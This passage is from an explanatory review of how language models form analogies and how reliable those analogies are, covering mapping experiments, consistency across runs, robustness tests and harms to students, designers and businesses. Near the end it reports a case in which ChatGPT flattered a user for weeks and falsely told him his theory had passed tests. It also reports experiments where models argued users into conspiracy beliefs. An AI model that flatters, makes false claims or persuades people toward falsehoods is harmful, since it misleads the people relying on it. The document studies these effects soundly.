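Replacing the first pair helped when the model had failed to extract the relation from the original one. The success of patching suggests that in other cases the model had extracted the relation but did not apply it to the new item, a step people usually find easy once they have seen the relation. Patching changes the model's computation directly, so it is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. However, the figures are optimistic because they come from whichever combination of layers worked best, and the test covered only authors, composers and official languages.

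For longer analogies, the researchers gave instruction-tuned models a short story and asked which of two others was analogous to it. The wrong option shared more of its nouns. To see how the models lined up the stories internally, Lee and colleagues defined a Mutual Alignment Score. For stories with $m$ and $n$ tokens, it is

$$\text{MAS} = \frac{\text{number of mutual best matches}}{\min(m, n)}$$

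Two tokens are a mutual best match if each is the other's most similar token in the opposite story, judged by the cosine similarity of their representations. If stories of 10 and 12 tokens have four such matches, the score is 0.4. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs".

When the models chose correctly, the first story aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor, most clearly in the middle layers. When they chose wrongly, the distractor often aligned better. The alignment score doesn't test whether the relations between matched words agree, so a high score doesn't prove that a mapping is valid. The link between alignment and correct choices is also only a correlation. The models had to choose one of the two stories, and the experiment did not measure whether poor alignment also makes their wording more hesitant.

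### How a small network learns to map

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model from scratch so that they could control everything it learned. They invented two groups of symbols with the same pattern of relations. The model learned these relations and most of the correspondences between the groups, then had to infer the rest.

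It first memorized the training examples, then learned to combine two relations, and only later worked out the missing correspondences. Shortly before that last step, corresponding symbols moved closer together in its embeddings. Minegishi and colleagues measured this with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the representation of symbol $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if symbols $i$ and $j$ correspond and 0 otherwise, so the energy falls as the representations of corresponding symbols get closer. The model then found a symbol's counterpart by adding a fixed vector to the symbol's representation, much as the parallelogram account describes.

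Energy fell similarly from layer to layer in Gemma 2 and Llama models as they solved puzzles of this kind. In these larger models, Minegishi and colleagues measured the alignment but not the addition, so their result doesn't contradict the weak parallelograms that Liu, Marjieh and colleagues found. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence is correlational. Their task also doesn't measure how distant two domains are.

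They also tested imperfect analogies by replacing some relations in one group with random ones. The small model became less accurate as they replaced more relations. Real analogies between distant fields are nearly always imperfect in this way, so the result gives some reason to expect more errors with them.

Vector addition may also help explain why a poor correspondence still produces an answer. The sum $C + (B - A)$ exists for any three words, however unrelated, and some word is always nearest to it. A large distance between the sum and that word could indicate a weak analogy, but the arithmetic doesn't require the model to use that information. This possible mechanism can't be the full explanation, because a language model can also write that no good comparison exists.

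### Whether the stated analogy drives the answer

When a model presents an analogy and then a conclusion, readers naturally assume that it used the analogy to reach the conclusion. Analogical prompting, which Yasunaga and colleagues introduced, depends on this assumption. The user asks the model to recall and solve several problems relevant to a new one, and then to solve the new one.

Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, tested whether the recalled problems have to be relevant. They asked GPT-3.5 for relevant problems in some runs and irrelevant ones in others, including questions about biology such as how photosynthesis works. These are the percentages of new problems that it solved:

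| Examples the model wrote first | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) | Five other reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant problems | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| Problems that do not apply | 75.5 | 36.1 | 61.9 |
| Random mathematics problems | 75.1 | 36.3 | not tested |
| Random biology questions | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

Relevant examples gave the worst results on both sets of mathematics problems. They gave the best average results on the other tasks, which included logic puzzles and sorting words, but only by a small margin. Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-8B also did worse on GSM8K with relevant examples.

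The likely reason is that relevant examples were harder, so the model made more mistakes in solving them. When the researchers checked 50 examples of each kind for MATH, 62% of the relevant ones had correct solutions, compared with 86% of the random mathematics problems. They then supplied the examples in the request, with the model's answers replaced by mostly correct ones from GPT-4. On MATH, this raised the score with relevant examples from 37.0% to 44.4%.

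Qin and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than relevance, but their results don't rule out some benefit from relevance. With corrected answers in the examples, GPT-3.5 scored 44.4% on MATH when given relevant examples and 40.0% when given random mathematics problems, though the gap may be partly due to chance. On GSM8K, the scores were almost the same. Replacing the answers in the relevant examples with random numbers lowered scores by only about one point, so GPT-3.5 evidently solved most of these problems without depending on those answers.

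These were close comparisons between exercises, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. An explanatory analogy differs in that the comparison is the answer the user wanted. But when a manager asks whether to rent out drones and the model gives a recommendation with an analogy, it may have reached the recommendation without using the analogy. Similarly, in the matching experiment, GPT-4 usually explained the failed training course without mentioning either story.

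If a model's recommendation doesn't depend on the analogy beside it, a sound recommendation is no evidence that the analogy is valid, and the confident wording may reflect only the recommendation. A manager could test this by asking for the recommendation again without the analogy. If the advice and its other reasons stay the same, the analogy was probably an illustration, and those reasons are the ones to check.

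## Unstable outputs, and what agreement between runs can show

A student who asks a model twice to explain an electric circuit may get two different analogies. How much this matters depends on which part of the analogy has changed:

- **Source.** One answer compares current to water, and the other compares it to a crowd pushing through gates.
- **Mapping.** Both answers use water, but the battery corresponds to a pump in one and to a tap in the other.
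- **Inference.** Both answers match the battery to a pump and the wire to a pipe. One concludes that cutting the wire stops the current, and the other that the current leaks out.

A change of source between runs can be useful variety. Models tend to produce too little variety, and the student may learn more from two sound comparisons than from one. A change of mapping is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove an error. A pump and a reservoir are both reasonable counterparts for a battery, but a tap is not. A change of inference is more serious, because two contradictory predictions about the same circuit can't both be true.

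Repeating a request shows the effect of random sampling, while rewording it shows whether irrelevant features of the request affect the answer. Repetition therefore reveals little at a temperature near zero, where the model gives almost the same answer every time, but rewording can be informative at any temperature.

### Calculating agreement

Suppose that ten runs of a request for an analogy choose water six times, a crowd three times and road traffic once. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The entropy of the choice, using logarithms to base 2, is

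$$H = -(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.3 \text{ bits}$$

The entropy would be zero if every run chose water, and about 1.6 bits if the three sources were equally common. It measures only how varied the choice is, so three useless sources chosen 6, 3 and 1 times would also score 1.3 bits.

To test the mapping, we fix the source. We ask ten more times for a comparison with water, and have the model list what each part of the circuit corresponds to. A simple measure of agreement is the share of all pairs of runs that give the same answer. If $n_k$ of the $n$ runs give answer $k$, this is

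$$A = \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

| Part of the circuit | Counterpart in ten runs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | water 10 | 1.00 |
| Voltage | pressure 9, flow rate 1 | 0.80 |
| Resistor | narrow pipe 8, half-closed valve 2 | 0.64 |
| Battery | pump 6, reservoir 3, tap 1 | 0.40 |

The average of 0.71 hides the low agreement on the battery. That row scores 0.40, hardly better than the 0.33 a model would average by picking one of three counterparts at random. It is therefore worth calculating agreement for each correspondence separately. Someone also has to read the answers, because the formula treats all differences alike. A narrow pipe and a half-closed valve both restrict the flow, so that disagreement is harmless, but the single tap is a mistake.

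To measure agreement on the inference, we take the six runs that chose the pump, assume the rest of their mapping is the same, and ask what happens when someone cuts the wire. If the answer is that the current stops in four runs and that it leaks out in two, agreement is 14/30, or 0.47. Since all six runs share the same mapping, the difference must come from what the model concluded from it.

Ten runs can easily miss a rare error. If the model maps the battery to a tap in one answer out of ten, the chance that this error doesn't appear in any of ten runs is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

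### Stable errors

High agreement doesn't show that a mapping is valid, and low agreement doesn't show that it is invalid:

| | Valid for explaining why the current flows | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Same in every run** | The battery is always a pump. | The battery is always a tap. |
| **Different between runs** | The battery is a pump in some runs and a reservoir in others. | The battery is a tap in some runs and a pipe in others. |

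Both analogies in the top row have an agreement of 1.00. A model that has learned a wrong correspondence will repeat it, so the most common answer across many runs will be wrong. Disagreement can be more informative. If four runs predict that the current stops and two predict that it leaks, at least two of the six are wrong.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 18 recent models answer questions that people find easy. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that test the same skill. Every model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the test required sixteen right answers per family, four to each question.

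Part of that fall occurs because a small error rate adds up over sixteen answers. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all sixteen answers right in about 70% of families ($0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$). It did so in 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in the same few questions.

The published scores also show how often four tries at the same question gave a mixture of right and wrong answers:

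| Model | Right all four times | Mixed | Wrong all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.9% | 24.5% | 14.6% |

Repeating a question would often have revealed that something was wrong with the answers of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model. GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always gave either four right answers or four wrong ones, so repetition would expose its errors only if the wrong answers differed from each other. These scores don't show whether they did. The failures also include a few refusals, all by Claude models.

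Variants were better at exposing failures. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. But the variants could have different right answers, so a user without an answer key couldn't simply check whether the answers matched.

The exam results are good evidence that a strong model can be wrong repeatedly about something easy, but they don't measure the stability of analogies. Kelly and colleagues planned a category of structural analogies, but none of its families passed their quality checks. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and they kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong.

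### Changing the form of a problem

Most research on how form affects analogies uses puzzles with an expected answer. In a letter-string problem, a solver might see "a b c d" change to "a b c e" and have to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved most types of these puzzles better than the average student in their study.

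Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested people and GPT models on analogy problems with altered alphabets. Some problems moved between 2 and 20 letters to new positions, and others replaced the letters with symbols. Each problem stated the new order. On the simplest type, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell sharply, most of all with symbols. People also did badly on harder problems. With one added complication, such as a reversed sequence, they scored 36% and GPT-3 scored 33%.

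The researchers also used grids of digits in which the solver works out the pattern and fills in a blank, normally in the bottom right corner. When they moved the blank elsewhere, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, and GPT-3.5's fell by the same amount. People's scores rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 had correctly located the blank in all nine test grids, so it probably understood the format. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to the scores of the models or people, so unfamiliar forms don't always lower scores.

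A third test varied the order of the answers. In data from Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was analogous to another. It chose correctly in 16 of 18 problems when the right story came first, but in only 11 when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell found a strong order effect in GPT-4 but not in people in their own test. They also found weaker evidence that paraphrasing a story affected the model more than people.

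Of these changes, only reordering the answers and paraphrasing clearly test for instability, because they don't change the question's meaning. A new alphabet creates a new problem with the same structure. A lower score on it shows that the model has trouble transferring a rule to unfamiliar material, but is little evidence of whether its answer to one fixed problem would change.

### Analogy or counting

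Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the scrambled alphabets might test counting more than analogy. A solver has to find a letter's position in an unfamiliar list and then count forward or back. GPT-4 did much worse than people at this unaided. When it could write and run code, it did about as well as people, using the code only to look up positions.

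Lewis and Mitchell had checked whether their models could name the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet, and the models usually could. But the problems in the reply used letters more than one place apart, which the check didn't cover.

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) provide evidence for both sides. They gave short letter-string problems to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine and four models. The problems used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet to test near transfer, and an invented list of symbols to test far transfer. Even the step to the unfamiliar symbols is much smaller than the one from a drug implant to a leaking storage tank.

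| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

In a separate test, the models had to name the letter or symbol one or two places before or after a given one. All four did worse at two places than at one, which supports the counting explanation. But Claude 3.5 did well with all three alphabets in this test, while its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. Counting can't be the full explanation, at least for that model.

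Some of the answers marked wrong were also defensible, because they followed a different rule that fit the example. If "a b" changes to "a c", then "g h" could change to "g i", by moving the last letter forward, or to "g c", by replacing the last letter with "c". The study counted only "g i" as correct. The models gave the literal answer, "g c", in 5% to 21% of cases, and people never did.

### Changing the wording or the order

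Stevenson and colleagues also tried five ways of asking the same questions. The four models averaged 74% when the problem was a full question, asking how a third string changes if the first turns into the second, and 52% when it was a bare pattern of letters in square brackets. Claude 3.5's scores ranged from 53% to 88%, and GPT-4o's only from 71% to 82%. The scores for single models are imprecise, with a standard error of about ten points, but the gap between the averages is unlikely to be due to chance. The table above uses the wording with the best average, so a user who chose another might get worse results.

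Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, tested whether the order of the facts affects the model's answer. In one problem, a square was matched to the string "C C C", a rectangle to "c c c" and a circle to "C C", and the solver had to give the string for an oval. The expected answer is "c c", because the longer shape in each pair has lowercase letters. Another version gave the same facts but listed the rectangle first, then the circle, then the square, so the square was no longer next to the rectangle.

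The 132 students in this experiment were divided between versions of the task. They did equally well with either order of the rows, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-405B all did worse when the rows were out of order. With the original order, a model's odds of giving the expected answer were about half the students' odds, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With the new order, a model's odds were between a fifth and a tenth of the students' odds. An explanation of a circuit might similarly depend on whether the user mentions the battery or the wires first, although the experiment didn't test explanations.

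Irrelevant words had a similar effect. People and models could usually complete the pattern from the strings alone, except for Llama-405B, which did so only about half the time. When the researchers put unrelated words such as "banana" and "fireplace" beside the strings, people's scores fell about 15 points from the original task, while Claude 3 Opus's fell about 50 and GPT-4's about 60. People were evidently much better than the models at ignoring the unrelated words.

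Other differences were smaller. Adding one irrelevant row lowered the scores of people and all three models by about 25 points. In a second experiment, in which the strings depended on facts such as how many legs an animal has, Claude 3 Opus did about as well as people in all four versions.

### The scrambled alphabet in 2026

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. In the first half of 2026, Donvito and Lieto wrote that no systematic assessment of how systems such as GPT-5.2 handle analogies and metaphors was available. Long, Xu and Parhi have since given the scrambled-alphabet problems to five newer models in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026). Each model solved 600 problems with letters next to each other in the new order and 600 with letters two places apart.

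| Model | Adjacent letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models now beat the 51.5% that people scored on the wider spacing in an earlier study. GPT-5.4 nearly solved the test, so an unfamiliar alphabet is no longer an obstacle for at least one model. The amount of reasoning also affected scores. At low effort, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on adjacent letters.

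The study used one scrambled alphabet and included no problems in normal order, so it can't show how much the scrambling worsened the weaker models' performance. They may have found this kind of puzzle hard even in normal order. The study also didn't report whether a model changed its answer when asked again. The tests with reordered rows, swapped answers and reworded questions are closer to what happens when a user asks for an analogy twice, but they still need similar reruns on current models.

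### Using uncertainty to find bad analogies

Software could use signs of uncertainty to flag doubtful analogies without knowing the right answer. Chen and colleagues tested six measures of uncertainty that need only the model's text. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 recall similar problems before solving 200 school mathematics problems and 200 programming problems, and had people score the answers from 0 to 100. The table shows GPT-4's results on complete answers. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the answers perfectly from most to least reliable.

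| Measure | What it calculates | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy | How widely the meanings are spread | 0.201 | 0.215 |
| Lexical similarity | Average similarity between pairs of embeddings | 0.296 | 0.113 |
| Eigenvalue sum | Overall structure of a network that links similar items | 0.039 | 0.027 |
| Eccentricity | Distances across that network | -0.005 | 0.021 |
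| Degree | Number and strength of its links | -0.127 | -0.012 |
| LUQ | Variation among neighbouring items | -0.101 | -0.130 |

Kernel language entropy and lexical similarity ranked the answers best, but still poorly. The other four measures were close to useless or slightly misleading.

The paper also leaves some doubt about what these numbers measure. It defines the score as a ratio of two areas, which can't be negative, so the published values were probably rescaled to give a random ranking a score of zero. A second table gives different figures for lexical similarity, such as 0.075 instead of 0.113 for programming. The formulas compare tokens within one answer, but the paper's review describes methods of this kind as comparing several answers, so it is unclear whether the study measured agreement between runs at all.

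For both models and both subjects, the two best measures scored lower on complete answers than on the recalled problems alone. Chen and colleagues base their claim about transfer on this drop, but uncertainty can predict errors less well even when the model is no more uncertain.

Suppose a model's uncertainty about four recalled problems is 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and it solves the last two incorrectly. The score is 1 because the wrong solutions have the highest uncertainty. The model's uncertainty about the four final answers is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the first and last are wrong. Uncertainty now ranks the answers no better than chance, so the score drops even though the model is much less uncertain than before.

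The study's results tables don't give the average uncertainty at each step or the share of errors that first appear during the transfer, and it would need one of these to show that most uncertainty arises there. The patching experiments by Lee, Song and colleagues are better evidence that transfer is a weak step, because some of their models had extracted a relation but failed to apply it until the researchers intervened.

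Neither study tested analogies between distant fields. When a model adapts one arithmetic exercise to another, both exercises follow the same rules. A model that draws an analogy from plumbing to circuits also has to account for where the rules differ, for example when someone cuts a pipe or a wire.

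## What invalid analogies do to the people who use them

An invalid analogy may lead a designer to spend an afternoon testing a bad idea, a student to carry a misunderstanding into an exam, or a company to close shops. Researchers have measured some of these effects in classrooms and design tasks, mostly with small groups and older models. Evidence on the effects in business and research is more limited.

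### Why readers accept a bad comparison

Readers are familiar with taps, so the analogy "a battery is like a tap" feels clear to them whether or not the mapping is right. They can learn something false about batteries and still feel that they understand them.

Checking a comparison takes knowledge of both fields, and many readers have only one. Which one they have depends on what they are doing:

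| Reader | Knows well | Error they could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| A student new to electric circuits | Taps and water (source) | A false conclusion about current |
| An engineer designing a drug implant | The implant (target) | A false claim about how pollution spreads underground |
| A manager comparing the company with a famous failure | The company (target) | A false story about why the other company failed |

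In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a paper he had co-written. The summary included a finding that poetry improves memory by 27%, but the paper analysed poems from community workshops on environmental change and never measured memory. He noticed the error only because the paper was his own.

Readers who can't judge the content may judge the style instead. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a research news page, summarizes a 2026 study in which users rated a fluent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The study tested facts, not analogies. The two chatbots differed in both style and accuracy, so users may have noticed the errors and marked one chatbot down for them and the other about as much for its curtness. Even then, the fluent style would have offset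 the errors in their ratings.

People tend to suspect that machines lack human intuition and judgment. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more its users dropped that suspicion, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Sundar points out that a chatbot's answer seems tailored because it addresses the user's exact question. An analogy can seem even more tailored, since a user can ask for one drawn from football or cooking.

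Liao and Sundar also found that verification tools can make users more sceptical, but such tools only help people who use them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne report in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) that people kept relying on a chatbot's answers in search tasks even when they had fact-checking tools. Some users always checked and others never did. A warm tone made people more likely to agree with wrong answers. Those who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but this may be because careful people are more likely to look for a second source. Even users who always check facts could miss a bad mapping in an analogy.

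### Teaching

The most direct evidence of harm comes from a test that Shao and colleagues gave at a Chinese high school. They used four of their GPT-4o analogies, for concepts the students had not yet learned: nuclear fission and fusion, wave-particle duality, blood sugar regulation and the immune response. One group read textbook explanations, and the other read the same explanations, each preceded by an analogy. Everyone then answered 20 multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. After the researchers removed incomplete papers, each group had 22 students.

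The students with analogies did better in biology (p = 0.042) but not in physics. With groups this small, that is weak evidence that the analogies helped in biology. The difference between subjects isn't evidence that analogies suit biology better, because the physics analogies were worse. Both biology analogies were correct. Of the two physics analogies, the one for fission and fusion was wrong, and the one for wave-particle duality required students to imagine something that doesn't exist. Students also got more of the physics questions right overall, which left less room for an analogy to help.

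Students who read the wrong analogy did no better than the others on any of the five questions about fission and fusion. Some of the students who read the analogy recognized that it was wrong.

One of the correct analogies may have misled students more. In the immune response, cells such as B cells recognize antigens, the molecules that identify an invader, and plasma cells release the antibodies that help eliminate it. The analogy covered the plasma cells' job but left out recognition. On one question, the group with the analogy scored 27 percentage points lower, a difference of about six students. Their wrong answers suggest that some thought plasma cells recognize antigens, although they also had a correct textbook explanation. Two of the four students interviewed from this group said they read the analogy first and didn't return to the textbook if the answer already seemed clear.

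Six students making this mistake on one question out of twenty could be chance, but the mistake closely matches what the analogy leaves out. A stronger model would not eliminate this risk, because every analogy leaves something out. Even with an analogy that came from people, the medical students who learned about blood flow from household plumbing made a similar mistake.

Analogies raised confidence more consistently than they raised scores. Students given analogies were more confident in both subjects. Of the four concepts, confidence rose most clearly for wave-particle duality, where their answers were not significantly more accurate. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in both groups, with correlations of 0.2 or less for every concept, so the analogies didn't create that problem, but they didn't help students tell which of their answers were right either.

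Shao and colleagues conclude that such analogies from GPT-4o were not yet suitable for students learning without supervision. Results were better when teachers stepped in. In a second study, two teachers gave 12 lessons over one week to two classes with 50 students in total. One class had lessons with analogies that the teachers had chosen and edited, while the other had ordinary lessons. The researchers report positive feedback and better homework in the class with analogies, although other differences between the two classes could explain these results.

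The teachers thought many of the original analogies were unnecessary or too complicated. The physics teacher was happy to compare a nuclear chain reaction to falling dominoes, but saw no everyday counterpart for the conversion of mass into energy. He thought the errors came from forcing a single comparison to cover every feature of a concept.

Students can also make their own analogies. Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics*, analysed about 800 responses from a university physics course in 2024. Students had to explain, in language for a second grader, the Morse potential curve, which shows how the energy of two bonded atoms changes with the distance between them. They seldom used an analogy, unlike the chatbots they then gave the same task. When asked to explain the curve through an everyday interest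 of their choice, the students came up with a wide range of comparisons.

The argument for having students build their own analogies is that they are then more likely to know where the analogy fails. In an example from earlier research on teaching, a student who is just told that an atom is like the solar system might conclude that electrons attract each other, as planets do, when electrons actually repel. Sirnoorkar and colleagues compared explanations and did not test which students learned more, so their study doesn't show that ready-made analogies from a chatbot harm learning.

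They did design the activity around a UNESCO flowchart on using ChatGPT in universities. The flowchart discourages use when accuracy matters and the user cannot verify the output. A beginner who relies on an analogy to learn a new concept is often in that position.

### Design and problem solving

An invalid analogy can still help a designer who treats it as a prompt for ideas. In *Fluid Transformers and Creative Analogies*, Ding, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. They wrote six problems, including how to reopen a travel agency after the pandemic when former employees had left the industry. The model then described similar problems in other settings. Each of 110 people recruited online worked on one problem with two of these analogies.

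People added something to their description of the problem in 84% of the 220 responses and rejected part of it in about 10%. Their median rating of the analogies' helpfulness was 4 out of 5. These results are now of historical interest, since the model is several generations old. They probably overstate the analogies' effect even at the time, because the task asked people what they might add or change and no group answered the same question without an analogy.

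One participant with the travel agency problem read about a farmer who was allowed to use pesticides again but couldn't afford them. The participant concluded that the agency also had a money problem and couldn't pay staff after being closed for so long. This argument is invalid because the farmer's finances are no evidence about the agency's, and the original problem gave a different reason for the staff shortage. But the suspicion is reasonable, and the owner could settle it by looking at the accounts.

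Ding and colleagues also found that it was hard to predict which analogies would help. One researcher judged in advance whether each analogy looked useful, but those judgments had practically no correlation with the ratings from people who used the analogies. One participant called the analogies "a bit random and not the best fit" but said that they offered a slightly different angle.

The study is also known for its estimate that up to about 25% of the outputs were potentially harmful. Five people screened 108 analogies for bias, illegal behaviour and content that could cause distress. Each person flagged between 1 and 27 analogies. At least one person flagged 28 of the analogies (26%), and two or more people flagged ten of them. Eight of those ten were potentially upsetting, such as one about a woman trying to leave an abusive relationship. Of the other two, one stereotyped an African village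 and one described smuggling liquor in the 1920s. Nobody screened for bad reasoning, so the 26% doesn't show how many of the analogies were invalid.

In the more recent *Analogical reasoning with large language models*, Kokate and Onkar (2026) had 24 design students generate ideas in groups, some of which used a tool that supplied analogies written by a language model. Experts rated those groups' ideas as more novel. This fits the finding about octopus cars and sofa sneakers, where almost any assigned source made people's ideas more original. The tool also had students try to resolve a contradiction, so the analogies may account for only part of the improvement.

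Neither study measured the harm from a bad mapping. The harm is probably small while the ideas are only proposals and grows once somebody builds one without testing it.

### Business decisions

How reliable an analogy has to be depends on what it costs to be wrong. Suppose that acting on an analogy gains $G$ if it fits the problem and loses $L$ if it doesn't, and that $p$ is the probability that it fits. Acting is worthwhile on average when

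$$pG - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If testing a design idea takes one day and a success saves 20, an analogy is worth trying when it has more than about a 5% chance of fitting. If a company would gain $5 million by closing its branches when the analogy behind the decision fits, and lose $10 million when it doesn't, the chance of a fit has to be above about 67%. (These figures are invented.) A decision-maker with low precision can therefore do well at brainstorming but badly at strategy.

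Management writers call acting on a bad idea an error of commission, and passing up a good one an error of omission. Kodak and Blockbuster are popular examples of omission. Kodak built an early digital camera in 1975, went on earning most of its profit from film, and filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012. Blockbuster rented films from thousands of shops and filed in 2010, after many of its customers had switched to DVDs by post and then to streaming. People usually tell both stories to warn against ignoring a new technology, and the stories are so familiar that a model could apply them to almost any established company with a new competitor.

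Suppose the head of a chain of opticians asks whether to close its branches, and a model replies that the chain is the next Blockbuster. Both businesses pay rent on many shops and face cheaper competitors online, but Blockbuster's shops lost their purpose because films could reach customers without them. Glasses can also arrive by post, but a full eye test still needs equipment and usually a visit. If most customers come for the test, the chain would be making a mistake by closing its branches to avoid repeating Blockbuster's failure to act.

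The Kodak story can also mislead because the popular version gets the source wrong. Kodak invested heavily in digital cameras and led US sales of them in 2005, but they earned far less than film had, and phones later replaced most of them. In the popular version, Kodak simply ignored digital cameras, so the lesson is to move into a new technology quickly. A company that followed this lesson could hurry into a business that will never make up for its old profits. Its managers might not notice the mistake even if they knew their own company very well, because the mistake is about Kodak.

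These examples illustrate how an analogy could go wrong, but neither company failed because of advice from a language model. The experiment with the beams and the dolphins measured how often students and models chose the wrong story, but the companies in it were fictional. Harm to real companies is plausible, but the experiment doesn't estimate how large it would be.

### Research and grand theories

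In research, the worst outcome is that someone builds a whole theory on connections that don't hold. In August 2025, the New York Times reported the case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto and had spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o. A question about pi developed into a supposed new kind of mathematics in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT told him that the theory could break the encryption that protects the internet, and later linked it to inventions such as a levitation beam. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He warned government agencies. He stopped believing in the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini, which said the chance that it was true was close to zero.

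The harm to Brooks is well documented, but it is unclear how much analogy contributed to it. Carrying one idea from arithmetic into cryptography and then into physics resembles reasoning by analogy without checking the mapping. But the newspaper mainly documented flattery and false claims that the theory had passed tests, which could have convinced him without any analogy. We also can't tell from a single case how common such episodes are or whether current models would behave the same way. The case does fit the finding by Yazan and colleagues that people who consult a second AI source tend to be more accurate.

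The same readiness to connect distant fields makes models useful to researchers, as successful transfers of methods between sciences show. In Brooks's case, however, the analogies were praised instead of tested.

Controlled experiments show that a chatbot can make people believe false things, at least when instructed to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Several leading models changed beliefs substantially in both directions. Participants whose model argued for the conspiracy found it more informative and collaborative than the others found theirs, and came away with more trust in AI. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

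None of this tested analogies, and invalid analogies are usually not meant to deceive. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the conspiracies, and telling other models to provide only accurate information made their arguments far less effective. These remedies may not prevent invalid analogies. A model could follow the accuracy instruction in every sentence and still write one.

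## Checking a single analogy, from its mapping to its predictions

A model that gets every fact right can still map the facts badly, and it can repeat the same bad mapping in every run. People who plan to act on an analogy therefore need a way to check the mapping itself. They can do this in seven steps:

1. Write out the mapping, including everything the conclusion mentions.
2. Check the facts about the source and the facts about the target separately.
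3. Make sure that each element has one counterpart, and that matched relations connect matched elements.
4. Find the relation in the source that leads to the conclusion, and ask whether it also holds in the target.
5. Look for other differences that would block the conclusion.
6. State a prediction that could turn out to be false.
7. Test it.

The test comes last because it usually takes the most work. Suppose a language model tells a banking regulator, "A bank run is like an avalanche, so small controlled runs prevent large ones." The advice sounds sensible because ski patrols do set off small avalanches with explosives to keep a dangerous amount of snow from building up.

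### Writing out the mapping

| Avalanche (source) | Bank run (target) |
|---|---|
| A skier who disturbs the snow | A rumour about the bank |
| A large avalanche | A run that ruins the bank |
| A ski patrol | A regulator |
| A small avalanche set off on purpose | A small run set off on purpose |
| Unstable snow | ? |
| Less snow left to slide | ? |

The conclusion depends on what the snow corresponds to, which the model's sentence leaves unclear. The snow could be either the deposits that customers might withdraw or the customers' fear. Both sound natural, so a reader can easily switch between them without noticing.

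### Facts and counterparts

The facts on each side of the analogy are correct. A small avalanche removes snow that could have joined a larger one. According to the economics site Econlib, a bank run happens when many depositors fear that their bank can't repay them and all try to withdraw at once. The bank holds only a small part of their money in cash, so it has to sell assets in a hurry, and the losses can make it insolvent.

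The trouble starts with the counterparts. In a small run, deposits leave the bank as snow leaves the slope. But the conclusion also needs the customers to be calmer afterwards, so the snow has to stand for fear as well:

- Source: releasing *snow* lowers the amount of *snow* left.
- Target: releasing *deposits* lowers the amount of *fear* left.

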